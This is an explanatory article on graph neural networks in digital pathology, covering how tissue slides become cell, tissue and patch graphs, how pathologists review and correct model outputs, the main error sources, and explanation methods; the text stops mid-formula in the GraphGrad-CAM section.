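# How pathologists oversee graph-based diagnostic models and correct their errors

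## How does a graph model read a slide, and where does the pathologist come in?

Pathologists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue, which they view under a microscope or as digital scans. A graph-based diagnostic model is a program that converts a scan into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and uses it to calculate a diagnosis or a grade of severity. The nodes may represent single cells, regions of tissue or small squares of the image, and the edges connect those that are close together or look alike. Most recent models of this type are graph neural networks (GNNs), which update each node's description using those of its neighbours.

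Digital pathology began using graphs in the 1990s and graph neural networks (GNNs) in 2018. In *Graph neural networks in histopathology*, Brussee, Buzzanca and colleagues (2025) found 204 papers that applied GNNs to tissue images between September 2018 and November 2024. Most of the work concerns cancer, and the tasks include grading cancers, sorting tumours into subtypes, predicting survival and classifying single cells.

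A pathologist's oversight of such a model can range from reviewing its result to changing the graph used to produce it. How much this oversight can achieve depends on the steps between tissue and score, because a mistake at any step can carry through to the score.

### From biopsy to graph

Laboratory staff cut a biopsy into thin sections, mount them on glass and stain them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn nuclei blue and most other tissue pink. A scanner then records the complete slide at high magnification. This whole-slide image can hold billions of pixels, too many for an ordinary image network to process at once, so developers usually cut it into small squares, called patches, and run an image network such as a convolutional neural network (CNN) on each. *Hierarchical Graph Representations in Digital Pathology* (Pati, Jaume and colleagues, 2021) explains that a patch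 at high magnification shows the cells but little of their surroundings, and that lowering the magnification to show more of the surroundings blurs the cells. A graph eases this problem by keeping only a short description of each object and its links to others, so that a large and irregular piece of tissue fits into one model.

In a *cell graph*, each node is a cell, or in practice a nucleus, because nuclei are what software can find reliably enough. The graph captures the shape, type and spatial arrangement of cells, but loses much of what lies between the nuclei, including the supporting tissue and the outline of glands. In *GrapHist*, Öğüt, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2026) measured that loss by training two versions of a cell-graph model on about 11 million small graphs from breast cancer slides. One version had only the nuclei and the distances between them. The other had 74 additional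 measurements for each edge, which describe the strip of image between the two nuclei and how the nuclei compare. On BRACS, a collection of breast lesions that differ partly in the architecture of the ducts, the additional measurements raised the macro F1 score from 60.3 to 69.0. (Macro F1 averages over the diagnostic classes a measure that falls with both missed and false calls; 100 is perfect.) On BACH, another breast collection, the score was about the same without them (69.2) as with them (69.0). Whether a plain cell graph is enough seems to depend on the diagnosis.

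In a *tissue graph*, each node is a larger region, such as a stretch of epithelium (the tissue that lines ducts and surfaces), supporting tissue or dead tissue. Software groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, merges similar groups into regions, then draws an edge between any two regions that share a border. The graph preserves the layout of the tissue but not individual cells, so a handful of abnormal nuclei can be averaged out within their region.

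*Patch graphs* use the squares as nodes. They are practical because they need no nucleus detection and can cover a complete slide, but a square is not a biological object, so its border may cut through a gland. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Graph-Based Deep Learning for Computational Histopathology* that glands vary so much in size and shape that no patch size suits them all.

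*Hierarchical graphs* combine scales. Pati and colleagues built one with a cell graph, a tissue graph, and links that assign each cell to the region around it. The model processes the cells first and passes the results up to the regions, roughly as a pathologist relates the look of single cells to the structure they sit in. Combining scales makes the model bigger and more complicated, and it still depends on how well the software found the nuclei.

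### From graph to score

The first step in building a cell graph is detection, in which a separate program, such as HoVer-Net or StarDist, outlines the nuclei. If the program misses a nucleus, that nucleus never becomes a node, and no later step adds it.

Next, the software describes each nucleus with a list of numbers. Öğüt and colleagues use 96 measurements of shape, texture and colour. Pati and colleagues instead cut out a small image around each nucleus and use the numbers a pre-trained CNN produces from it. This choice affects oversight because a pathologist can compare a measured nuclear area with the slide, but a single number from inside a CNN has no obvious counterpart in the tissue.

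Then the software draws edges. Brussee and colleagues list four common rules:

- join all nodes closer than a set distance
- join each node to its *k* nearest neighbours
- join regions that share a border
- use Delaunay triangulation, which connects points into triangles so that no other point falls inside the circle through a triangle's corners

Developers often combine these rules. Öğüt and colleagues triangulate and then delete edges longer than 100 micrometres, while Pati and colleagues start from nearest neighbours and also remove long edges. None of these rules detects interactions between cells. *A Hierarchical Framework for Graph Structure Learning in Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) uses proximity on the grounds that an image alone does not reliably show which cells interact. An edge therefore means "near" or "similar", and a pathologist should not take it for a biological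 finding.

The fourth step is message passing. Write $h_v^{t}$ for the description of node $v$ after $t$ rounds and $N(v)$ for the set of its neighbours. In the general form that Pati and colleagues give, each round does two things:

$$a_v^{t+1} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{t} : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

$$h_v^{t+1} = \text{UPDATE}\big(h_v^{t},\, a_v^{t+1}\big)$$

AGGREGATE condenses the neighbours' descriptions into one, for example by taking their sum or mean, and has to give the same answer in whatever order the neighbours come. UPDATE merges the result with the node's own description. After $T$ rounds a node's description can reflect anything up to $T$ edges away. The last step, pooling, condenses all the nodes into one description of the graph, from which the model calculates its output:

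$$h_G = \text{READOUT}\big(\{h_v^{T} : v \in V\}\big)$$

where $V$ is the set of all nodes.

In a toy example, four nuclei, A, B, C and D, lie in a line, and an edge joins each adjacent pair. Each nucleus has a number for how suspicious it looks. In one round of message passing, each nucleus's number becomes the mean of its own number and its neighbours' numbers.

| Nucleus | Value at the start | Calculation | Value after one round |
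|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.8 | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.2 | (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 | 0.37 |
| D | 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.15 |

The slide score is the mean of the last column, 0.50. With a threshold of 0.45 the model reports the slide as positive.

C's score has risen from 0.2 to 0.37 although C itself has not changed. A pathologist who sees C marked as mildly suspicious and finds an ordinary nucleus has not necessarily found an error, since the score now describes C together with its surroundings. The slide score is 0.50 with or without message passing, but only because the two end nuclei and the two middle ones happen to have the same average. With other values, message passing would generally change the slide score, because B and C have two neighbours each and count for more in the final mean (7/24 each) than A and D (5/24 each).

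Real models describe each node with a long list of numbers and learn from labelled examples how to weight those numbers. Some, called graph attention networks, also learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Pooling can use a plain or weighted mean, and some models merge nodes in stages before computing the final score.

A graph model can also label individual edges instead of giving the whole slide a single score. In *A graph neural network framework for mapping histological topology in oral mucosal tissue*, Nair, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022) scanned 13 biopsies from the mouth, nine from patients who had received a blood stem cell transplant and four from healthy people. A CNN finds the nuclei and sorts them into four types, and a GNN then labels each edge between nuclei according to whether it crosses the basement membrane, the thin layer beneath the epithelium. For training and testing,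 histology experts drew the membrane on 42 image tiles, which gave 172,114 labeled edges, of which 10,123 cross it. Because each edge joins two visible nuclei, a pathologist can check each prediction against the slide. Nair and colleagues contrast this with models that go straight from graph to diagnosis and leave the intermediate findings implicit.

### What the pathologist can do about a result

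Suppose a pathologist does a *review*, a check of the model's output on one case, and disagrees with the positive result for the four-nucleus slide. The simplest response is to *override* the result by reporting the slide as negative. The patient gets the pathologist's diagnosis, but the model has not changed and would still score the slide at 0.50. Pathologists oversee AIM-NASH, a liver biopsy tool with scores from GNNs, in the same way, by accepting or rejecting its output.

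A *correction* changes the graph itself. Suppose the pathologist recognises B as a harmless cell that just looks dark, and lowers its value from 0.8 to 0.2. The model repeats the round of message passing, the four nuclei come out at 0.55, 0.43, 0.17 and 0.15, and the slide score falls to about 0.33, which is negative. Changing B also changed the values of A and C. A correction is therefore more powerful than an override but also riskier, because it can change the scores of parts of the slide that the pathologist never looked at. If the software allows it, the pathologist might instead change a node's label, or add or remove an edge.

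*Retraining* happens later, separately from the current patient's diagnosis. Developers add cases that pathologists have overridden or corrected to the training data and adjust the model's internal weights. Only retraining changes how the model handles future slides. It can also change results that used to be right, so the new version needs its own testing. The phrase "a human in the loop" fits all of these arrangements, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model will repeat an error that a pathologist has corrected.

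It also matters when the pathologist sees the model's output. The review article *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* mentions AI for preparing slides in advance, triage and second opinions, and these uses imply different reading orders. If the pathologist reads first, an independent diagnosis is on record before the output appears, so any disagreement is easy to see, but the pathologist has to read every slide in full. If the AI goes first, it can sort the cases or mark suspicious areas before anyone opens them. That can save time, but a slide that the model wrongly ranks as harmless may get a late or hurried look. The pathologist can also read the slide with the model's findings shown as an overlay, a coloured layer on the slide, but then it is hard to tell afterwards which judgements were the pathologist's own. Results from a study of one reading order may not hold for another.

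### How studies measure accuracy

Researchers check a model's or pathologist's diagnosis against a *reference standard*, the diagnosis they treat as correct. In pathology this is often the joint opinion of several experts. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased slides that the model or pathologist calls diseased, and *specificity* is the share of healthy slides they call healthy.

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool for Screening Prostate Needle Biopsies*, a study from outside the graph literature, evaluates an AI tool on 150 slides. Two specialist pathologists set the reference standard and settled their disagreements by consensus. The AI found all 109 malignant slides (100% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 38 of the 41 benign ones (93% specificity). Eleven pathologists read the same slides without AI, and their consensus caught 107 of the malignant slides (98%)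 and cleared 39 of the benign ones (95%). With only 41 benign slides, the difference in specificity comes from a single slide and is too small to mean much.

Grades need another measure, since a reader who is one grade off has made a smaller mistake than one who is three off. *Weighted kappa* takes account of this:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, E_{ij}}$$

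Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of slides to which one reader gives grade $i$ and the other gives grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each grade. In the common quadratic version, the weight $w_{ij}$ is $(i-j)^2$, so a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

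Pathologists fall well short of a kappa of 1. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection and grading*, individual pathologists reached quadratic kappas of 0.62 to 0.80 on one set of biopsies and 0.64 to 0.76 on another. The AI tool reached 0.77 and 0.72. The same tool's kappa rose to 0.90 and 0.86 when contested cases were left out and only those with a pathologist consensus were counted. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who set the reference standard and which slides were excluded.

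All these figures for AI describe *standalone performance*, the accuracy of a model with no pathologist involved. So does the comparison by Pati and colleagues, in which their hierarchical model sorted breast lesions into seven classes about as well as three pathologists working without it. An *AI-assisted read*, in which a pathologist sees the model's output and then decides, has to be measured separately. It may be more accurate than either the model or the pathologist alone, or less accurate if the pathologist abandons a correct opinion for a wrong suggestion.

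### The 2021 call for correctable models, and the models since

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reviewed 28 applications of graph models to tissue images and called for more research on systems that let a pathologist refine a graph model's decision. They described these systems as "an important safety mechanism for detecting and correcting algorithmic errors" and wanted them to be simple enough for clinicians to adopt.

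This is weak evidence for the safety claim. The passage cites a review of explainable deep learning in medical imaging and *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020), in which pathologists had AI help with grading but did not edit a graph. Neither work tests whether experts can find and repair a graph model's errors. The survey's sentence is best read as a research proposal, and a reasonable one, because a pathologist can recognise and name the nodes of a cell or tissue graph.

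Research has since gone mostly in other directions. Brussee and colleagues pick out four trends:

- hierarchical graphs
- graphs with edges that the model learns during training
- models that combine the slide with other data, such as gene activity
- hypergraphs, in which one edge can join many nodes at once

They discuss half a dozen other developments more briefly, but not refinement by pathologists, which some of the trends may make harder. Anyone can check an edge based on a distance rule by measuring the distance, but a learned edge may join two distant patches for reasons that aren't visible on the slide. *Can We Go Beyond Visual Features?* (2025) lists several recent methods with learned edges.

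The other large change is the arrival of foundation models, big image networks that developers train on great numbers of unlabelled slides and then adapt to many tasks. Graph models increasingly take their node descriptions from these models. In the other direction, *Cellular-Communication-Level Interpretability for Pathology Foundation Models via Graph Distillation on Microenvironment* (2026) joins each nucleus to its five nearest neighbours and uses the resulting graph to interpret what an image foundation model has learned.

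It is still unclear whether graphs make a model more reliable in a new hospital. The positions of cells do not change with the stain or the scanner, which should help as long as the software still finds the nuclei. Brussee and colleagues knew of no direct comparison with image networks that would prove this, but *GrapHist* now provides a partial one. Öğüt and colleagues trained their cell-graph model and two image models on the same breast slides, then tested them on other collections. On BACH, the plain graph model scored 69.2 and the better image model 59.3. On nuclei from many organs, however, even the fuller version of *GrapHist* (63.3) scored lower than a graph model that had foundation-model features and had trained on labelled examples from that same collection (67.6).

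## Where do graph models go wrong, and which errors can a pathologist see?

Suppose the detection program misses nucleus B on the four-nucleus slide. A has no neighbour and keeps its value of 0.9, while C and D are each other's only neighbours and both become 0.15. The slide score falls from 0.50 to 0.40, below the threshold of 0.45, so the result changes from positive to negative. A pathologist who receives only the word "negative" cannot tell that a nucleus is missing. If an overlay outlines the detected nuclei, the pathologist can easily see that B has no outline.

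Many errors are harder to see. Some are visible only in the graph, so someone would have to inspect the edges, or the node values before and after message passing. Others can't be seen in an individual case, and researchers find them only by testing the model on many slides with known diagnoses.

| Error | What happens | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Poor stain, blur, air bubble or pen mark | Nuclei go missing or get wrong measurements | On the slide, although software can also fail on a slide that looks fine |
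| Missed, merged or false nucleus | The graph has too few or too many nodes | On the slide, with an overlay of outlines |
| Wrong cell type | A node carries the wrong label | On the slide, with an overlay coloured by type |
| Misleading description from a CNN | A node carries wrong numbers that have no name | Nowhere |
| Nuclei or patches left out by design | Part of the tissue has no node | Only in the graph |
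| Badly chosen edges | Nodes mix with the wrong neighbours | Only in the graph |
| Too much message passing | A small lesion takes on the values around it | Only in the graph |
| Pooling over many nodes | A rare focus barely moves the score | Only in the graph |
| Disputed or biased training labels | The model learns one group's habits | Nowhere |
| Shortcut, such as the hospital's stain | The score follows something other than the disease | Nowhere |

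### Stain, scan and nucleus detection

A pathologist will usually notice a bubble or a blurred area, but it is harder to anticipate that software will misread a slide that a person reads easily. *K-CLUE* (2026), which did not study graph models, compared nucleus detectors on tissue with an immunohistochemical stain, which turns nuclei brown if they contain a chosen protein and leaves the rest blue. HoVer-NeXt and CellViT++, which were trained mainly on slides with blue nuclei, often missed the brown ones. StarDist, which relies on shape instead of colour, found more nuclei but still missed many. In a stain for Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells, the brown nuclei mark the cells that the pathologist wants to count, so a graph that relied on such a detector would lose its most informative nodes first.

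Crowded nuclei cause other errors. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls separating touching or overlapping nuclei the hardest part of outlining them. Blurred boundaries can also make software split one nucleus or merge two, according to *A Comprehensive Overview of Computational Nuclei Segmentation Methods in Digital Pathology* (2023). The four-nucleus slide gives an idea of how such errors affect a score.

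| Error | Node values after one round | Slide score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85, 0.63, 0.37, 0.15 | 0.50 | Positive |
| B is missing | 0.90, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.40 | Negative |
| B is missing and the edge rule joins A to C | 0.55, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.37 | Negative |
| A and B merge into one nucleus with value 0.85 | 0.53, 0.38, 0.15 | 0.35 | Negative |
| A speck of dirt next to D becomes a nucleus with value 0.1 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.37, 0.13, 0.10 | 0.42 | Negative |

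The merge lowers the score because two suspicious nuclei now count as one. The speck of dirt lowers it by adding another low value to the mean.

No later step can add a missed nucleus, but a GNN could in principle reject a false one. In *Combining graph neural networks and computer vision methods for cell nuclei classification*, Pérez-Cano, Sansano Valero and colleagues (2024) tried this on the nuclei that HoVer-Net had found in lung tissue, but false nuclei were so rare in the training data that the part of the network meant to reject them accepted every nucleus. The network also became worse at classifying cells as healthy or tumour.

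Some nuclei are absent from the graph because developers chose to leave them out. *CGC-Net* (2019), an early cell-graph model for grading colorectal cancer, keeps only a representative sample of nuclei to remove redundancy. *Cellular-Communication-Level Interpretability for Pathology Foundation Models via Graph Distillation on Microenvironment* leaves out nuclei near the border of a patch and rejects any patch with fewer than five nuclei left. In both cases, an overlay of every detected nucleus would look complete, so a pathologist could see the omissions only if the overlay marked which nuclei entered the graph.

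*NINEPINS* (Yen, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) provides a limited test of how much nucleus detection errors affect a graph model's final result. The team trained one detector on full outlines of nuclei and another on a single click per nucleus, which made its output up to 10% worse. They then trained CGC-Net to tell tumour from normal lymph node tissue, once on graphs from each detector. Average accuracy was 93.5% with the better detector and 91.6% with the worse, but the difference may be chance, because the worse detector came out ahead in one of the three test rounds, by 94.2% to 88.2%. The design also tends to understate the effect of detection errors, because each classifier could adapt to its own detector's errors during training. A finished model cannot do that when a new stain makes its detector miss nuclei.

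*Towards Scalable Context-Aware Single-Cell Spatial Transcriptomics Prediction from Histology Images* (2026) reports a test closer to that situation, but on another kind of pathology AI. Its model, CELLO, predicts the gene activity of single cells. CELLO's original score was low, with a correlation of 0.13 between predicted and measured activity. On 3,000 test patches, randomly deleting 10%, 20% and 40% of the cells lowered the score by 0.9%, 1.8% and 4.6%, though the score seems to cover only the cells that remained. Randomly shifting cell positions lowered it by 0.9% at 10 pixels and 17.4% at 80 pixels.

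Random deletion is also a milder test than real detection errors, which affect particular cells. *HiGATE* (Dad, He and Shen, 2026) describes a model that joins a cell graph to a graph of tissue regions. Its accuracy fell by 61.3% when the researchers scrambled the descriptions of the 10% of cells that an explanation method had ranked as most important, compared with 18.7% when they scrambled randomly chosen cells. A model may therefore stay accurate after losing many ordinary nuclei but fail after losing the few on which the diagnosis depends. None of these experiments measured how often removing nuclei changes a finished model's diagnosis, which a hospital would want to know.

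Errors in cell type are also uneven. *HIEGNet* (2025) presents a graph model that classifies glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, and includes T cells and macrophages among its nodes. On 12 hand-annotated patches, a fine-tuned neural network was best at finding T cells, while a simpler contour method was usually better for macrophages. Using one method for both would leave more errors in one type than the other and distort the balance that the graph is supposed to capture. *Intraoperative margin assessment for basal cell carcinoma with deep learning* (2024) describes a tool for checking whether a surgeon has removed all of a skin cancer. Its cell typing reached an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1 on slides from the same institution, a good result that still leaves many wrong labels among thousands of cells.

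### Edges

Edges are harder to check than nuclei because the tissue contains no correct set of edges to compare them with, but they can still have a large effect on accuracy. In *Approximate Bilevel Graph Structure Learning for Histopathology Image Classification*, Paul, Lund and colleagues (2025) built a model that draws a cell graph inside each patch and then a second graph that joins the patches. They varied the radius within which two nuclei get an edge, and measured how accurately the model sorted 300 colorectal images into normal tissue, low-grade cancer and high-grade cancer, and how accurately it told tumour from areas rich in lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, in 1,072 melanoma images.

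| Radius (pixels) | Colorectal accuracy | Melanoma accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| 128 | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| 256 | 90.7% | 95.2% |

Colorectal grading depends on how well the cells form glands. A short radius breaks a gland into fragments, and a long one joins unrelated cells. The melanoma task depends on the look and density of the cells, which any radius captures. Patch size also affected colorectal grading more than the melanoma task. Colorectal accuracy was 92.7% with patches 512 pixels wide and 97.3% at 768 pixels, while melanoma accuracy varied by about one percentage point. Differences of one point are within the spread between test rounds, but the drops in colorectal accuracy at radii of 32 and 256 pixels are well outside it.

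These experiments concern a choice that developers make before training. A related error can occur later, because a radius set in pixels covers a different physical distance at each magnification. Paul and colleagues shrank their 40× melanoma scans to match the 20× ones. Otherwise, 64 pixels would have covered half the distance on the 40× slides. A pathologist would see every nucleus on such a slide correctly located and outlined, but the graph edges would reach only half as far as intended.

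A patch graph can join patches that are close together or patches that look alike. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) joins them by position, because two tumour patches can look the same but belong to different glands or to different parts of the invading edge. Its follow-up, *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026), joins each patch to its eight nearest neighbours by default. In *Hypergraph Mamba for Efficient Whole Slide Image Understanding* (2025), three neighbours worked best on one set of slides, and results gradually worsened with more.

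The nearest-neighbour rule can also produce two different graphs from the same image. Nair and colleagues point out that its result can depend on the order in which the software lists the nuclei, for instance when two candidates are equally far away. They chose Delaunay triangulation partly for this reason.

Learned edges can make a model more accurate, but they are harder for a pathologist to judge than edges set by a fixed rule. When Paul and colleagues replaced their learned edges between patches with a fixed similarity rule, colorectal accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.0% and melanoma accuracy from 96.3% to 95.2%. In one melanoma image, the learned edges joined a patch full of lymphocytes to similar patches, many of them far away. A pathologist can confirm that the patches look alike, but not that joining them improves the prediction.

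### Message passing and pooling

Even with correct nodes and edges, repeated message passing makes neighbours more alike. On the four-nucleus slide, A starts 0.8 above D, and the gap shrinks to 0.70 after one round, 0.48 after two and 0.36 after three. When nodes become too similar to tell apart, researchers call it over-smoothing. *Hypergraph Mamba for Efficient Whole Slide Image Understanding* attributes a drop in performance to over-smoothing when a model has too many layers (each layer is one round of message passing).

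Small lesions are the most vulnerable to averaging. A lone nucleus with a value of 0.9 and six neighbours at 0.1 drops to 0.21 after one round. The same averaging can also help a model. Pérez-Cano and colleagues explain that their lung model in effect assumes that a cell surrounded by tumour cells is probably one too. Using the graph reduced the average error in the estimated share of tumour cells from 11.9 to 1.0 percentage points. The graph also helped with healthy airway cells that look like tumour cells, because the empty space of the airway gave their part of the graph a distinctive shape. But a model with this assumption avoids labelling a single cell differently from its neighbours, and an isolated tumour cell is sometimes what the pathologist is looking for. *A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024) describes a method that goes further and refines cell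 types by assuming that all nuclei in a cluster are of the same type. A pathologist who reviews such a model should pay particular attention to single cells that differ from their surroundings.

Pooling can hide a focus of suspicious nuclei that message passing has left intact. If a slide has 990 nuclei scored at 0.1 and ten at 0.9, the plain mean is 0.108, against 0.100 for a slide with no suspicious nuclei. The slide score alone would not reveal the focus, but an overlay of the node values would show ten bright spots next to a negative result, and a pathologist could act on that.

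*The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training in the Generalization* (Pereira, Verdelho and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, where the deposits can be tiny. A graph with one node per patch reached 92.2% accuracy. Graphs that merged patches into larger regions reached 77.4% at best, and graphs with only nine nodes per slide reached 70.9%. The nine-node graphs also lost all information about position, so averaging may not explain the whole drop.

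Sampling can leave a focus out of the graph altogether. Dad and colleagues graded breast cancer from whole slides using 20 patches per slide, chosen to balance cell density with coverage, although a slide can hold tens of thousands. Twenty patches may be enough to grade the tumour as a whole, but a model that used the same sampling to look for a small deposit would often have no node for it. The pathologist needs to know which patches the model used, because a negative result covers only those.

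### Training labels

A model learns from labels that are pathologists' judgements, and pathologists who grade the same prostate biopsies agree only moderately well. *Restaining-based annotation for cancer histology segmentation to overcome annotation-related limitations among pathologists* (2023), a study of pathology AI other than graph models, cites earlier work in which networks that outline cells tolerated random label errors but were sensitive to biased ones. Random errors partly cancel out because they point in different directions, but a model learns any habit that all its annotators share, such as grading borderline glands too low.

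Reviewing single cases is a poor defence against this, because the output looks like a reasonable grade and a pathologist trained in the same tradition will tend to agree with it. The colorectal results of Paul and colleagues suggest where such errors would be concentrated. Their model made eight errors in 300 images, five of them cancers that it called normal. Most involved low-grade cancer, usually defined as a tumour in which glands make up at least half. Near that limit, two pathologists could reasonably give different labels, so some of a model's "errors" may be disagreements with whoever labelled the image.

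Test sets can hide errors on ambiguous cells. Pérez-Cano and colleagues chose the test patients whose labels the expert was most certain of. This makes the comparison between models cleaner, but the results provide little evidence of how the models perform on cells that experts disagree about.

### New hospitals and shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the disease. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer slides and stains all its slides darker, a model can score well by measuring darkness. It will fail at a hospital where dark slides are mostly benign.

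Pereira and colleagues used two collections of lymph node slides to test graph models on new hospitals. They report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random cancer slide above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In the first collection, the training and test sets both mixed slides from two hospitals. In the second, they held out one of five hospitals for testing in each round.

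| Model | Hospitals mixed | One hospital held out |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.711 | 0.790 |
| No graph, with training against shortcuts | 0.920 | 0.852 |
| Patch graph | 0.923 | 0.837 |
| Patch graph, with training against shortcuts | 0.910 | 0.823 |

The graph model's fall from 0.923 to 0.837 does not isolate the effect of moving to a new hospital, because the two collections differ in other ways. The plain model without a graph did better on the second collection. On held-out hospitals, the graph model beat the plain model, but the model with special training and no graph did slightly better still, though the difference was within the spread between rounds. Pereira and colleagues' conclusion that the graph alone provides the robustness they had hoped to get from the special training is therefore stronger than their results support. Three of the five hospitals also shared a scanner, so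 a new hospital did not always mean a new scanner, and the design cannot separate the effects of scanner, stain and patients.

They also grouped the graph model's descriptions of slides and found that one group held only normal slides and the other only tumour slides. They read this as a sign that the model relies on disease instead of colour. However, the slides came from the training set, which a model can separate using shortcuts. Dad and colleagues list validation across several medical centres as future work.

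Graphs may introduce a shortcut of their own by letting a model rely on the number of cells. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026), which studied gene activity rather than diagnosis, found that the output of graph networks varied strongly with the number of cells in a patch, even when the networks were untrained. A baseline that only counted cells reached correlations with gene activity of up to 0.44 on some sets of slides but only 0.03 on others. The graph networks did capture more than the cell count. Cell density is also a real diagnostic sign, so using it is not necessarily wrong, but a section cut too thick also contains more nuclei, and a pathologist who checked every node on that slide would find no mistake.

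Testing can miss a model's shortcuts if the data are split badly. Paul and colleagues split their colorectal data by image, but the 300 images came from only 68 slides, so images from the same slide may have appeared in both the training and test sets. The model could then have scored higher by recognising a slide's stain. The possible overlap does not show that it did, but its 97.3% accuracy probably overstates how well it would perform on data from elsewhere.

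### Are graphs easier to check?

According to Brussee and colleagues, one advantage of GNNs is that pathologists can investigate how a prediction depends on entities such as cells, whereas explanations of image networks are usually only in terms of pixels. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues go further and write that graph models with interpretability methods allow pathologists "to directly comprehend and reason for the outcomes".

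Errors are easiest for a pathologist to see when the graph's nodes represent cells or glands. A pathologist can tell whether an outline fits a nucleus, whether the label "lymphocyte" is right and whether a region follows the border of a gland. These checks catch missed, merged and mislabelled nodes. Checking every cell, however, would take too long. Dad and colleagues assume 100,000 nuclei for a whole slide, which would take almost 28 hours to check at one second each. In practice, a pathologist can check a sample or the areas that matter most for the diagnosis. Glands are fewer and larger, so checking all of them is more realistic.

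The claim is weaker for patches. In the models of Pereira and colleagues, a CNN describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. The pathologist can look at the tissue in the patch but cannot check those numbers. A patch may look plainly benign yet have numbers close to those of a tumour patch.

The graph also contributes less to this benefit than the claim suggests. Any program that outlines and labels cells lets a pathologist check them, whether or not it then builds a graph. The graph adds edges, message passing and pooling, and errors in these steps are harder to see than a badly drawn nucleus. Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in a graph and similar ones in an image network, then counting the errors pathologists find in each. The studies above measure model accuracy, not how many of these errors a pathologist would catch.

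## Do explanations help a pathologist find a graph model's mistakes?

An overlay of detected tissue features, like the one pathologists see in AIM-NASH, shows what a model found on a slide but not which findings determined the result. A pathologist who cannot check every nucleus needs to know where to look first. Explanation methods are meant to identify the few nodes, edges or measurements that most affect a prediction, and usually present them as a heatmap or highlighted cells.

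An explanation can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep three properties apart.

| Property | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The explanation points to things that a pathologist considers relevant to the diagnosis | Ask pathologists to rate it, or compare it with the features they look for |
| Faithfulness | It points to things on which the model's output really depended | Remove or change the highlighted nodes and measure how much the output changes |
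| Usefulness | Pathologists who see it catch more wrong outputs, without rejecting more right ones | Give pathologists a mix of right and wrong outputs, with and without the explanation |

Researchers have tested whether explanations for graph models of tissue are plausible and faithful. None of the studies described here tested whether the explanations are useful by asking pathologists to find known errors with them.

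### How the main methods work

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced a method that searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the model's prediction. In symbols, it looks for the subgraph $G_S$, with node descriptions $X_S$, that solves

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S, X_S), \qquad |G_S| \le K$$

Here $Y$ is the model's prediction, $H$ measures uncertainty, and $K$ limits the subgraph's size. The mutual information $MI$ is the amount by which the subgraph reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since the model is already trained, $H(Y)$ is fixed, so the task is to find the small subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction.

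Even a modest graph has too many subgraphs to try one by one. GNNExplainer instead learns a mask $M$, with one adjustable number for each edge:

$$\min_{M}\; -\log P\big(Y = \hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

$A$ records which nodes share an edge, $X$ holds the node descriptions, and $\hat{y}$ is the class the model predicted. The function $\sigma$ turns each number in the mask into a value between 0 (edge off) and 1 (edge on), and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The software adjusts the mask in small steps to make $\hat{y}$ as probable as possible, with a penalty for keeping many edges. It then drops the edges with low values. A second mask can select the most important measurements in the node descriptions.

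For tissue, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, apply the mask to nodes instead of edges, because cells mean more to a pathologist than edges drawn by a distance rule. On the four-nucleus slide, where A and B look suspicious and C and D do not, a mask limited to two nuclei would keep A and B, because that pair alone scores 0.85, more than any other pair. Jaume and colleagues stop the search if the predicted class changes, so the highlighted cells always support the model's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

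*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this objective captures whether a subgraph is sufficient for the prediction, but not whether it is necessary. If a slide contains hundreds of similar tumour nuclei, the ten that an explanation highlights may be enough for a positive result, but another ten may be enough too. A pathologist who dismisses the highlighted ten as artefacts has therefore not shown that the result is wrong.

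*GraphGrad-CAM* uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. Write $h_{v,k}^{t}$ for the $k$-th number in node $v$'s description after $t$ rounds of message passing, and $y$ for the model's score for the class it predicts. The method first works out how much each of these numbers matters on average across all nodes $V$, and then how strongly each node expresses the numbers that matter:

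$$w_k^{t} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u \in V} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{u,k}^{t}}, \qquad \text{importance}(v) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k^{t}\, h_{v,k}^{t}\Big)$$

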